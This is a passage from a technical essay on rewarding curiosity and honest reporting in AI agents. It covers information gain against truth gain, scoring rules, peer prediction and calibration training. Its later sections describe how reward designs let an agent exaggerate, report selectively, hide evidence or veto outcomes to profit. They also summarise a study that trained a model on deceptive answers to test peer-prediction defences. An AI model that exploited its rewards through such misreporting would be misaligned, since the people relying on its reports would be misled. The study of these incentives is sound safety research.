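where N is the number of times the search has visited the branch. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches the search has neglected. With the model GPT-4o and 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this method found 5–29% more surprises than other ways of searching. The advantage over always following the best branch disappeared with a newer reasoning model.

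Agarwal and colleagues then had three people judge each hypothesis from four of the datasets. All the raters had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field.

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to raters | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the model's belief | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked whether it is surprised | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked whether it is interested | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
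| Model asked whether it is useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the shift in the model's belief worked far better than asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising. Part of the difference is to be expected, because only the reward for belief shift requires the evidence to overturn a belief, and people share many of a language model's beliefs. The raters did not find the surprising hypotheses more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but recruited them through an online survey platform, and they typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Among the raters most familiar with the subject, the rate of surprise was 62%.

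Agarwal and colleagues revised the method in February 2026. The model now chooses among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or declines to comment, which separates ignorance from conflicting evidence. The reward is now the change in the mean of the belief, scaled so that asking more often doesn't increase it.

They also explain why they combine the two sets of answers by formula instead of using only the later answers. GPT-4o first gave a probability of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, as if it had held no earlier belief. The formula gives 0.74. But if the two sets of facts are equally strong, Bayes' rule for a true-or-false hypothesis leaves the probability at 0.96. The formula preserves some of the prior belief, but it moves the probability towards 0.5 even when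 the evidence is balanced.

The model doesn't learn from these discoveries, because its parameters stay fixed and the system prompts it for its prior belief without showing it earlier results. A reworded version of an old finding can therefore count as surprising again, just as repeated tests do for the agent that wipes its memory. A separate step merges duplicates only after the search has ended, but the tree search produced few of them in practice.

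### Whether this is curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore by chance and are not curious. Their co-author Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress in 1991. They argue that a trained model is a fixed function from a text to a prediction for the next token. Making the model's choices more random, running many attempts or giving it stored notes changes the input or how it picks tokens, but not the function.

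They count an agent as curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes during the task, chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions, and retains the improvement once the observations are no longer in its input. An agent without an assigned subject must also choose what to investigate.

Their argument about fixed functions would also rule out Orseau's agents, which are fixed functions too. The mixture ξ turns every history into a prediction by a rule that never changes, and its weights shift only because the history has grown. Amayuelas and colleagues partly accept this point, granting that a model that predicts better as its input grows may meet the first two requirements, and they base their argument on the other two. One of these, retaining improvements, matters for models with limited input but not for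 an ideal agent, which keeps its whole history. The other, choosing actions for what the agent will learn from them, is what separates a knowledge-seeker from other agents. A coding agent that tries ten fixes at random may happen to run the one test that distinguishes two explanations for a crash, but it doesn't run that test because it expects to learn from it.

Amayuelas and colleagues consider WorldLLM an existing system that meets the first four requirements. It keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each round of observations, and favors actions whose results the hypotheses predict poorly. In its tests, choosing actions by prediction error worked better than choosing them by learning progress, which was hard to estimate. Amayuelas and colleagues also approve of AutoDiscovery, though people still supply its datasets. They reject CDE because perplexity describes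 the model's own output. This criticism is fair to CDE's perplexity bonus but doesn't address its bonus for disagreement between critics.

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Perplexity (Dai and colleagues) | Variety in the model's output |
| Disagreement between critics (Dai and colleagues) | Uncertainty about the world, but only about the checker's verdict |
| Unfamiliar wrong responses (Gao and colleagues) | Variety in the model's output |
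| Certainty (Zhao and colleagues) | Lack of variety in the model's output |
| Repeated observations (Dupty and colleagues) | Variety in the environment's replies |
| Expected and actual screens (Li and colleagues) | Uncertainty about the world, mixed with noise and wording |
| Belief before and after an analysis (Agarwal and colleagues) | Change in belief about the world, within one dataset |

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, but Amayuelas and colleagues argue that it does so between tasks, whereas a curious agent must use what it has just observed to decide what to do next. The bonuses of Dai, Gao and Dupty all stop when training ends. The model keeps the habits it has formed, such as not repeating itself, but these methods give it no way to calculate what it would learn from an action.

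*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* contains no experiments, but it proposes a behavioural test for each of the first four requirements:

- The agent predicts the result of an action, and the tester scores the prediction against what happens.
- After a set of observations, the agent predicts new cases better than an identical agent that did not receive them.
- Among actions equally useful for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when the tester removes the reward for learning.
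- The improvement survives clearing the agent's input, but not clearing its stored memory as well.

Dupty and colleagues' comparison comes close to the third test, since the agent trained without the penalty made less informative searches. It falls short because a search that reveals something new in the simulated household usually also helps the agent find the target object. A proper test would have to offer the agent information that is useless for its task.

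## When a change of belief is a gain in truth

An agent that maximises information gain receives utility whenever its beliefs change, even when they become less accurate. On average, its beliefs become more accurate, provided that its model of the world is correct.

### A wrong reading still pays

In the earlier example of the worn dial, the agent assigns equal probability to environments A and B, and the dial points to the correct one 75% of the time. If the agent is in A, a correct reading raises the weight of A from 0.5 to 0.75, and a wrong reading raises the weight of B by the same amount. The information gain is 0.189 bits in both cases.

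The change in the log probability of the true environment μ does distinguish the two readings. Call it the truth gain:

truth gain(e) = log₂( w(μ|e) / w(μ) )

| Reading | Probability | Weight of A afterwards | Information gain | Truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.585 |
| Wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.189 | −1 |
| Average | | | 0.189 | 0.189 |

Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*, call evidence "misinformative" when this quantity is negative. They split the quantity into what amounts to the agent's surprise at the percept minus the surprise of someone who already knows the truth. Either reading surprises the agent by 1 bit. Someone who knew that the environment was A would be surprised by 0.415 bits at the right reading and 2 bits at the wrong one.

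Information gain is the agent's own estimate of its truth gain. After the dial points to A, the agent gives a probability of 0.75 to having gained 0.585 bits and 0.25 to having lost 1 bit, which averages 0.189. Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, put both quantities into one formula. The information in a change of belief from q₀ to q₁ is

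Σ_z r(z) · log₂( q₁(z) / q₀(z) )

where r is the best belief currently available about what is true. If r is the agent's new belief q₁, this is the KL divergence. If r is certainty about the truth, it is the truth gain.

On this view, the agent has to recompute the value of old evidence whenever it learns more. Suppose the worn dial gives a misleading reading, and the agent credits itself with 0.189 bits for it. The agent then reads the perfect dial. The first reading now counts as −1 bit and the second as 2 bits, because the weight of A fell from 0.5 to 0.25 and then rose to 1.

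Duersch and Catanach illustrate the difference with a program that classifies handwritten digits. The program started with equal probabilities for all ten digits. After seeing an image of a 0, it gave 0 a probability of 95.2% and 3 a probability of about 0.07%. The KL divergence for this change was 3.02 bits. They had deliberately mislabelled the image as a 3. The prediction scored −7.11 bits against this wrong label and 3.25 bits against the corrected one. The KL divergence was the same in both cases because its calculation doesn't use the label.

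Unlike KL gains, truth gains over successive steps sum to the gain over the whole history. The agent that wipes its memory and repeats its fuse tests therefore earns nothing from the cycle, because it gains 2 bits from the tests and loses 2 bits from the wipe.

Information gain and truth gain are equal on average only if the average is also taken over which environment is true. Suppose the agent already gives A a weight of 0.9, and A is the true environment. A correct reading of the worn dial yields an information gain of 0.04 bits and a misleading one 0.13 bits, because the misleading one changes the agent's beliefs more. The average information gain is 0.065 bits, but the average truth gain is only 0.009 bits. If B were the true environment, the average truth gain would be 0.62 bits. Weighting the two average truth gains by the agent's prior beliefs, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, gives 0.07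 bits, which is the information gain the agent expected before the reading.

### A badly chosen prior

The agent uses its own weights to compute that average, so a poor prior makes it misjudge the value of an observation. Suppose it gives A a weight of 0.99 but is in B. It expects to gain 0.008 bits from reading the worn dial, while the true average is 0.77 bits, about 100 times as much. It would delay reading the dial to do anything it expected to yield 0.01 bits.

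Such a prior delays the discovery but does not lead the agent away from the truth on average. If the true environment has any weight, the average truth gain of an action is KL(μ‖ξ), which is never negative. The agent's expected gain is at least w(μ) times that amount, which is 0.0077 bits here. Almost all the value it expects from the dial comes from the case it considers unlikely, but this is still a reason to look once it has used up the better options.

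### A truth outside the model class

If the true environment is missing from the class, the average is not guaranteed to be positive. This situation is called misspecification, which *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines as one in which no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true output. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that the dial is right 75% of the time in both of its environments.

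| How often the dial is right | Information gain, first reading | Average truth gain, first reading | Belief after many readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.189 | Nearly certain and right |
| 60% | 0.189 | −0.049 | Nearly certain and right |
| 40% | 0.189 | −0.366 | Nearly certain and wrong |

Truth gain here is measured on whether the answer is A or B, because none of the agent's hypotheses describes the dial correctly. At 60%, the agent trusts the first reading too much, so its truth gain from that reading is negative on average, though enough readings still lead it to the truth. At 40%, each further reading tends to push it towards the wrong answer. The agent receives the same reward for the first reading in every row, so the reward can't be used to detect these problems.

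The agent may also never look where its model is wrong. Ma, Gao and colleagues prove this in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) for an agent that chooses between two experiments. One measures an unknown quantity with some noise. Every hypothesis in the agent's class predicts that the other will give zero plus noise, but its results actually average some other number.

If the agent's uncertainty about the unknown quantity has variance v and the noise has variance σ², the expected gain from one more measurement is ½ · log₂(1 + v/σ²). If v equals σ² at the start, the expected gain is 0.5 bits. After 99 measurements it is 0.007 bits, still more than the zero bits the agent expects from the other experiment. The agent therefore repeats the measurement forever and grows more confident, while its prediction for the other experiment stays wrong. The proof covers an agent that looks one step ahead,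 but planning further ahead would not help, because the neglected experiment has no value to the agent in any plan.

The example is consistent with Orseau et al.'s result about untried actions, which assumes that the truth is in the class, but it shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

One response keeps the model class but chooses experiments more cautiously. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that when the model is wrong, expected information gain can favour experiments that look highly informative but are not. It treats the choice as a game in which nature picks the true process, within a set distance of the experimenter's model, and the experimenter picks the experiment with the best worst-case result. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes how beliefs respond to data and derives a matching version of information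 gain. In its tests, this version did about as well as the usual one when the model was correct and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

Ma and colleagues instead let the system change the class. It proposes a structural edit, such as a limit on how fast something can grow, together with an experiment to test whether the edit is needed. The best pairs are those whose predicted results no single member of the present class could explain. The system then runs the experiment and computes

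E = (probability the proposed alternatives gave the results) / (probability the best-fitting member of the class gives them)

The agent rejects its first class when E reaches 40 and sets higher thresholds for later ones. This keeps the chance of ever rejecting a correct class at 5% or less. The comparison favours the class, because the alternatives' predictions are fixed before each result, while the class is scored by whichever member turns out to fit best.

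The method recovered the exact mechanism in 89.5% of 400 simulated systems, using up to 32 experiments on each. A version that used the same test but chose edits and experiments separately succeeded in 79.5%. Choosing experiments where the candidate models disagreed succeeded in 57.75%, as one would expect if the models shared a mistake.

The system can use only the kinds of edit its designers supplied. In 200 further cases, these did not include the true mechanism. The system detected that its library was insufficient in 88% of these cases and accepted a false model in 5.5%. Detecting that every available theory is wrong is more than an ordinary Bayesian agent can do, but the system could not invent the missing mechanism.

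### Hypotheses that no evidence has separated

Even when an agent's hypothesis class contains the truth, the evidence may not favor the true hypothesis over a rival. For example, the hypothesis that emeralds will turn blue next Tuesday makes the same predictions until then as the hypothesis that they will stay green. Until then, Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor at every step, and their ratio remains the same as in the prior.

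Suppose the agent starts with a weight of 0.4 on "always green", 0.1 on "blue after Tuesday" and 0.5 on other hypotheses, and then rules out all the others. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2. Both have doubled, so the truth gain is 1 bit whichever of the two is true. If emeralds do turn blue, the agent has gained this bit but is now 80% sure that they stay green. A positive truth gain means only that the true hypothesis has more weight than before, and a false one can still have more weight than it.

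Only the prior favours "always green", for instance because a shorter program describes it. That preference may be sensible, but no observation before Tuesday supports it. Ma and colleagues recommend that when the available experiments cannot separate several theories, a discovery system should report all of them instead of picking one. An agent that reports them all makes no false claim about Tuesday, but it cannot give a single prediction to someone who needs one.

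### Whether information must be true

Philosophers have argued over whether something false can be information. Claude Shannon's theory of communication does not address the question, because it measures how improbable a message is. Shannon called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, wanted a measure for what sentences assert. Their example is a census of three people, each male or female and young or old, which allows 64 possible states. A sentence carries information by excluding some of them. "The first is a young man and the second a young woman" leaves four states and excludes 60. With p as the probability of the sentence before any evidence, they define two amounts:

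cont = 1 − p

inf = −log₂ p

If all states are equally probable, the example has a cont of 0.94 and an inf of 4 bits. A sentence that is true in every state excludes nothing and scores zero on both measures. A contradiction excludes all 64 states, so its cont is 1, the maximum, and its inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result. They wrote that a contradiction is "too informative to be true", and they did not mean information to imply truth.

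Orseau's first agent has two utilities: the prior weight of the environments it has discarded, which has the same form as cont, and the Shannon utility, which has the same form as inf. The agent cannot exploit contradictions, because its percepts come from the true environment and so never exclude that environment. An agent rewarded for the content of sentences it writes itself could exploit them by writing contradictory sentences.

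The philosopher Luciano Floridi took the contradiction result as a sign that the theory was wrong. Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, argues that information must "encapsulate" truth. In *How to account for information*, Floridi compares false information to a false friend, who is no friend at all. The amount of information in a true statement then depends on its distance ϑ from the actual situation:

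informativeness = 1 − ϑ²

A perfectly accurate statement has a distance of 0 and scores 1. A statement that is true in every possible situation has a distance of 1 and scores 0. False statements have negative distances, down to −1 for a contradiction, which also scores 0.

Floridi supports his claim that information must be true partly with a test on adjectives. A male constable is both male and a constable, but a false constable is not a constable. Floridi treats "false information" like "false constable", so false information is not information. Lundgren, who argues that information can be false, cites Scarantino and Piccinini's objection that this argument is circular, because only someone who already thinks information must be true would classify "false information" that way.

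Lundgren adds cases from ordinary use. A jury that hears two contradictory witnesses has to decide which testimony is true, and it would be odd to say it is deciding which is information. If information had to be true, a weather forecast would not count as information until the weather arrived. Requiring truth also creates a paradox. If the sentence "this is not semantic information" is true, it meets Floridi's conditions and so is information, which makes it false. If it is false, it is not information, which makes it true. In *Two paradoxes of semantic information*, Ferguson derives similar contradictions for theories that combine a truth requirement with Carnap and Bar-Hillel's possible states.

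Lundgren separates being information from being informative. False statements can be information, but how informative a statement is depends on its truth, so a contradiction is information without being informative. This distinction seems better because it explains the ordinary cases and keeps what Floridi wanted to protect. It also applies to agents, since an agent can be right to use a misleading dial reading as data even though the reading's truth gain is negative.

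One might also want a measure to account for how informative a statement is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The statement "201 people will come" is false, but it is more informative than the true statement "between 100 and 200 people will come".

Truth gain ranks the two beliefs the other way round. Suppose the caterer begins with every number from 1 to 1,000 equally likely. Believing the range raises the probability of 200 from 1/1,000 to 1/101, a gain of 3.3 bits. Being certain of 201 lowers it to zero, which is an infinite loss, the same as being certain of 900. Some philosophers have proposed measures of "truthlikeness", which give credit for being close to the truth. These suit the caterer better, but someone first has to decide which errors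 count as small.

### Rewards that the agent may never observe

The agent cannot compute its own truth gain, because the gain depends on which environment is true and the agent does not know that. Vanessa Kosoy studies rewards of this general kind in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. In one example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. She cares whether the donation saves a life but will probably never see the result.

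One can replace such a reward with a "perceived" one, which is the value the agent expects the true reward to have, given its observations. Kosoy shows that this leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged. Information gain is the perceived version of truth gain, so an agent that plans with its own beliefs behaves the same whichever of the two its designer chooses as the reward. Rewarding truth instead of belief change therefore would not help Ma and colleagues' agent. The agent would still assign zero value to the experiment that would expose its error, because it computes the expected truth gain from the same faulty class.

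The choice of reward does matter when measuring the agent's performance. Kosoy measures this by regret, the shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true environment from the start. With a perceived reward, that reference agent uses its knowledge to choose actions but must compute its reward as if it lacked that knowledge. The same is true of Ring and Orseau's "optimal" knowledge-seeker. The choice also matters if people who know the answer supply the reward during training. They could give the agent −1 bit for being misled, whereas a reward computed from its beliefs would be 0.189 bits.

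Some rewards that depend on the true state are impossible to learn. In Kosoy's simplest example, the right action differs between two hypotheses, but the agent observes the same thing whatever it does. It can never learn which hypothesis holds, even though none of its actions does irreversible harm. Kosoy compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no observable effects.

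Kosoy therefore defines states by their observable consequences. Two situations count as the same "instrumental state" if every course of action would produce the same observations with the same probabilities in both. The reward must be a continuous function of this state, and its value for a mixture of states must be the average of its values for each. Kosoy proves that for every such reward there is an experiment, certain to end, whose result is an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began.

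Suppose the reward is 1 in environment A and 0 in B, and the agent has only the worn dial but this time knows its true reliability. It can score a reading of A as 1.5 and a reading of B as −0.5. The average score is then 0.75 · 1.5 − 0.25 · 0.5 = 1 in A and 0.25 · 1.5 − 0.75 · 0.5 = 0 in B. These averages equal the true rewards, even though each individual score is wrong.

By this standard, a designer can sensibly reward an agent for being right about emeralds next Tuesday, because the agent can test the belief by waiting until Wednesday. The agent could not learn to pursue the goal of being right about a monster that nothing could reveal. Truth gain also depends on what the agent believed earlier. Kosoy allows rewards that depend on the history as well as the state, but an agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate those rewards again.

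Observing everything is not enough to know the reward. Kosoy describes a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold but does not know which metal is heavier until it weighs one. Testing can also spoil what is being tested, as in another example where an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening the box's shutter shows whether there are any paperclips, but it also sets the machinery moving at random and ruins them. The agent has to open the shutter sometimes to learn what its levers do, but keep it closed most of the time to have any paperclips.

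Kosoy's learning algorithm handles this by alternating long stretches of ordinary action with short experiments that estimate the reward. Its shortfall is provably bounded if the agent can observe the state of its world, the experiments take a limited time on average, and there are no traps.

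## Rewarding an agent for reporting what it found

An agent whose utility depends only on its own beliefs has no reason to tell anyone what it has learned. To reward it for reporting, a designer has to include a receiver who changes their beliefs in response to the agent's reports.

### From the world to the receiver

Let W be an unknown fact about the world, O everything the agent has observed, and M the message it sends. The message depends on the world only through what the agent has observed, so the data-processing inequality that limits a delusion box also limits a report:

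I(W; M) ≤ I(W; O)

An agent that has read the worn dial once has 0.189 bits of information about whether it is in environment A or B, and no report it makes can convey more. But the inequality applies to a receiver who knows how the agent chooses its messages. A receiver who believes whatever the agent says may change their beliefs by much more than the evidence justifies.

Suppose villagers who think their well is equally likely to be safe or contaminated ask an agent whether it is safe. The agent tests the water and comes to believe with 90% probability that it is. The villagers will adopt whatever probability the agent reports, and the designer rewards the agent for their information gain. An honest report of 90% earns 0.531 bits, while a claim that the well is certainly safe or certainly contaminated earns 1 bit, because the reward depends only on how far the villagers' belief moves,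 not on whether the water is safe.

Villagers who understood this reward would stop taking the agent's reports at face value. At best, the agent would be indifferent between the two extreme claims and would name the one it thought more likely. The villagers would then learn which claim it favored, but not whether it was 51% or 99% sure.

### The logarithmic payment

Suppose a laboratory later establishes whether the well was safe. The designer can wait for that outcome and pay

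log₂ q(outcome) − log₂ q₀(outcome)

where q₀ is the villagers' belief before the report and q their belief after it. This is the truth gain, calculated for the villagers' beliefs instead of the agent's. The table compares the two payments for an agent that believes the well is safe with a probability of 90%.

| Reported probability that the well is safe | Payment for change of belief | Expected logarithmic payment |
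|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.363 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.323 |
| 100% | 1 | −∞ |

Under the logarithmic payment, both understating and exaggerating cost the agent something. To prove that honesty is always best, let p be the agent's belief and r its report, which the villagers adopt. The agent's expected payment is

Σ_x p(x) · log₂( r(x)/q₀(x) ) = KL(p‖q₀) − KL(p‖r)

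The report affects only the last term. That term can't be negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = r(x)/p(x) gives

Σ_x p(x) · ln( r(x)/p(x) ) ≤ Σ_x p(x) · ( r(x)/p(x) − 1 ) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The left side is −KL(p‖r), in units of natural logarithms. So KL(p‖r) is at least zero, and is zero only when the report equals the belief. An honest agent has an expected reward of KL(p‖q₀), which is what the reward for change of belief would give it for the same report. Exaggerating to 99% lowers its expected reward by KL(p‖r), or 0.208 bits.

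Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, call a scoring rule proper if the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. They generalised an earlier result by McCarthy that describes all such rules. In the well example, an honest agent's expected payment is a convex curve when plotted against its belief, falling from 1 bit at 0% to zero at 50% and rising to 1 bit at 100%. If the agent is paid for change of belief, it receives the height of the curve at the probability it reports, so it reports 0% or 100%, where the curve is highest. Under the logarithmic rule, its expected payment is instead the height, at its true belief, of the tangent drawn at the reported probability. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so the agent does best by reporting its true belief, where the tangent touches the curve. Other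 convex curves give other proper rules.

One of these is the Brier score, −(r − a)², where r is the reported probability and a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty never exceeds 1, but the rule only weakly discourages exaggeration. An agent that is 90% sure expects a score of −0.09 if it reports 90%, −0.098 if it reports 99% and −0.10 if it claims certainty. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for a false claim of certainty, which no real reward system can impose.

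### One payment for finding out and telling

The logarithmic rule also gives the agent a reason to gather information. The online post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* proves this in a few lines. Suppose the rule pays b · log₂ r(X) for a report about a question X. An honest agent expects −b · H(X). If it can observe Y before reporting, it expects −b · H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains after the observation. The observation is therefore worth

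b · ( H(X) − H(X|Y) ) = b · I(X; Y)

so b is the price of one bit. At $10 per bit, reading the worn dial once is worth $1.89 to an agent that starts at even odds, and a second reading is worth $1.43. If each reading costs $1.50, the agent reads the dial once and reports 75%.

Such an agent values observations about the rewarded question just as an information-seeking agent does. *Decision, Inference, and Information* makes the same connection starting from active inference, a theory of agents that act partly to reduce their own uncertainty. Because the true state is hidden, an information-seeking agent applies the logarithmic score to its own beliefs, and information gain is the expected rise in that score. An agent rewarded for its reports instead has them scored against the outcome.

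This is the closest that published work seems to come to joining gathering and reporting in one objective. It covers a single question that someone else has chosen and can eventually check. The knowledge-seeking agents of Orseau and later researchers investigate the whole environment, but their utility leaves out the receiver. One could combine the two by maximising the expected value of

log₂ q_T(μ) − log₂ q₀(μ)

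where μ is the true environment and q₀ and q_T are the receiver's weights for it at the start and the end. For a receiver who interprets the messages correctly, this expected value is I(W; M), with W now standing for the environment. The agent would have to gather information before it could pass any on. No published agent appears to have this objective, and paying for it would require someone to know μ.

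### When nobody can check the answer

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) list reasons why a payer may be unable to reward a report by comparing it with an outcome. There may be no objective outcome, as with a product's "quality", or the product's owners may be the only people who know it. The outcome may also come too late to motivate anyone. Their solution, peer prediction, scores each report by how well it predicts someone else's report.

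Rewarding people simply for agreeing doesn't ensure that they report honestly. In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A rater has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low. A rater who has a bad experience should still give the next rater a 0.54 probability of having a good one, so a reward for agreement would lead them to report a good experience.

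Peer prediction uses the first rater's report to forecast the second rater's, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. If the first rater reports "good", the system forecasts a 0.71 probability that the second will say "good". If the first reports "bad", the forecast is 0.54. After a bad experience, the first rater expects a score of −1.00 bits for saying "bad" and −1.10 for saying "good", so honesty is best if the second rater is honest. Raters don't need to calculate anything themselves, but they must trust whoever runs the system to do it correctly.

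As with an ordinary scoring rule, larger payments can induce effort, but they may have to be very large. In this example, a rater who says "good" without trying the product expects to score −0.947 bits, while one who tries it and reports honestly expects to score −0.912. If trying the product costs $1, the system has to pay about $29 per bit to make the effort worthwhile.

Honesty is only one of the possible equilibria, where nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour. If everyone always says "good", each rater receives log₂ 0.71, or −0.49 bits, which is better than the −0.91 they expect from honest reports, and nobody has to try the product. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that a suitable scoring rule and a slight change to the method can reward honesty more than any other equilibrium.

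That result does not guarantee honest reports if raters have something easier to agree on. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade each other's essays and can base their grades on length or formatting without reading the essays. The paper covers methods that need no advance knowledge of how the raters' information is distributed. None of these methods can distinguish grades based on quality from grades based on such surface features, so none can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward.

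An alternative is to have a teaching assistant grade a few essays at random. Students receive a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and a fixed payment for the rest. If the assistant checks often enough, honest effort is each student's best strategy whatever the others do. This requires fewer checks than adding the same kind of check to the existing peer-prediction methods that allow it. Checking a few reports against the truth can therefore be more useful than comparing many reports with each other.

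Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. A small "expert" model estimates how probable one model's answer is, with and without having seen another's. The model whose answer the expert has seen receives

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

This is the logarithmic reward with another model's answer in place of the outcome. Leaving information out lowers the score, because a fuller answer helps the expert predict more. A model that solves a difficult problem can often also show where others will go wrong.

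In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favor the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In separate tests, a judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked with models over 100 times the expert's size.

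The answers for training came from four copies of the same model, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so honest answers were in the majority. If most of the models shared a false belief, an answer based on it would predict the other answers well and score highly. Qiu and colleagues' theorems show that no model gains much by deceiving on its own when the pool is large and varied, but they do not cover models that collude.

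### What a proper rule leaves open

A report can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the agent takes ten samples from the well. A clean sample is twice as likely if the well is safe, and a dirty one is twice as likely if it is contaminated. Five come back clean and five dirty, so the probability that the well is safe stays at 50%. If the agent mentions only the clean samples and the villagers think it took only five, they will think the probability is 97%.

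Rewarding each true statement would reward this selective report. The logarithmic rule, applied to the villagers' final belief, gives it an expected score of −1.54 bits, compared with zero for the complete record. So a proper scoring rule discourages selective reporting on the question it scores, but not on other questions. If the agent noticed a crack in a nearby bridge while collecting the samples, it would get no reward for mentioning it.

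The designer must also decide whether to score the number the agent states or the belief the villagers end up with. Suppose the correct probability is 90%, but the villagers are wary and treat stated odds of 9 to 1 as only 3 to 1, and 81 to 1 as 9 to 1. An agent scored on its stated number should honestly say 90%, which leaves the villagers at 75%. An agent scored on their belief should overstate its confidence and say 98.8%, so that they end up at 90%.

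Another problem is that a report may change the outcome it predicts. Miller and colleagues mention a member of an admissions committee who can veto a student and so make any negative rating come true. Suppose the prior is even and this member thinks the student has a 90% chance of admission. The member would earn an expected 0.531 bits for an honest forecast, but 1 bit for forecasting certain rejection and then vetoing the student.

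Useful warnings have the opposite problem, because people who act on them can make them wrong. If the agent reports a 90% chance that the wall of the well will collapse, the villagers may repair it. If they do, the wall stands and the agent receives log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits, for a warning that may have saved lives. It would have received nothing for staying silent. An agent that foresees the repair could forecast that the wall will stand, but the villagers might then not repair it.

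The reward also subtracts a score for what the receiver believed beforehand, so the agent benefits if the receiver starts out wrong. If the villagers had given the well only a 10% chance of being safe, the agent's expected reward for honestly reporting 90% would be 2.54 bits instead of 0.531.

The agent gains nothing by misleading the villagers first and correcting them later if both reports are scored. Truth gains add up, so moving them from 50% to 10% and then to 90% earns the same total as moving them straight from 50% to 90%. But the agent can gain by lowering their starting belief in a way that the reward doesn't count, such as hiding an earlier laboratory report or delaying another tester.

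Fixing q₀ in advance, at a value the agent cannot influence, removes this incentive. But the village then rewards the agent in full for information the village may later get without its help. The post on the price of information suggests lowering b after key information becomes public. If the agent expects this, it again has a reason to keep that information private.

### Paying language models for calibrated answers

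Training on checked answers usually gives a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess can then only help, and the model has no reason to reveal that it is guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer and added a Brier score to the reward:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

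One might worry that the model would give answers it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, to get a perfect score for calibration. But if an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model reports q = p, the expected reward is

p − p · (1 − p) = p²

The expected reward increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. This is not always true if a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. With natural logarithms, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule with bounded scores can be combined with a reward for correctness while preserving the incentive to give the most likely answer.

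Tests of the method used a 7-billion-parameter model and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. A third of the cases had one of the two relevant paragraphs removed, and another third had both removed. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is correct.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
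|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training the model to report its confidence honestly barely reduced its accuracy. The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to other kinds of question, where the calibration error was still large, at 0.21. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. Asking a model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

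Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a simpler report, in which the model either answers or says that it doesn't know. It receives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being correct has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the model should answer only if p is above one half. These were the results for an 8-billion-parameter model that could consult retrieved documents:

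| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
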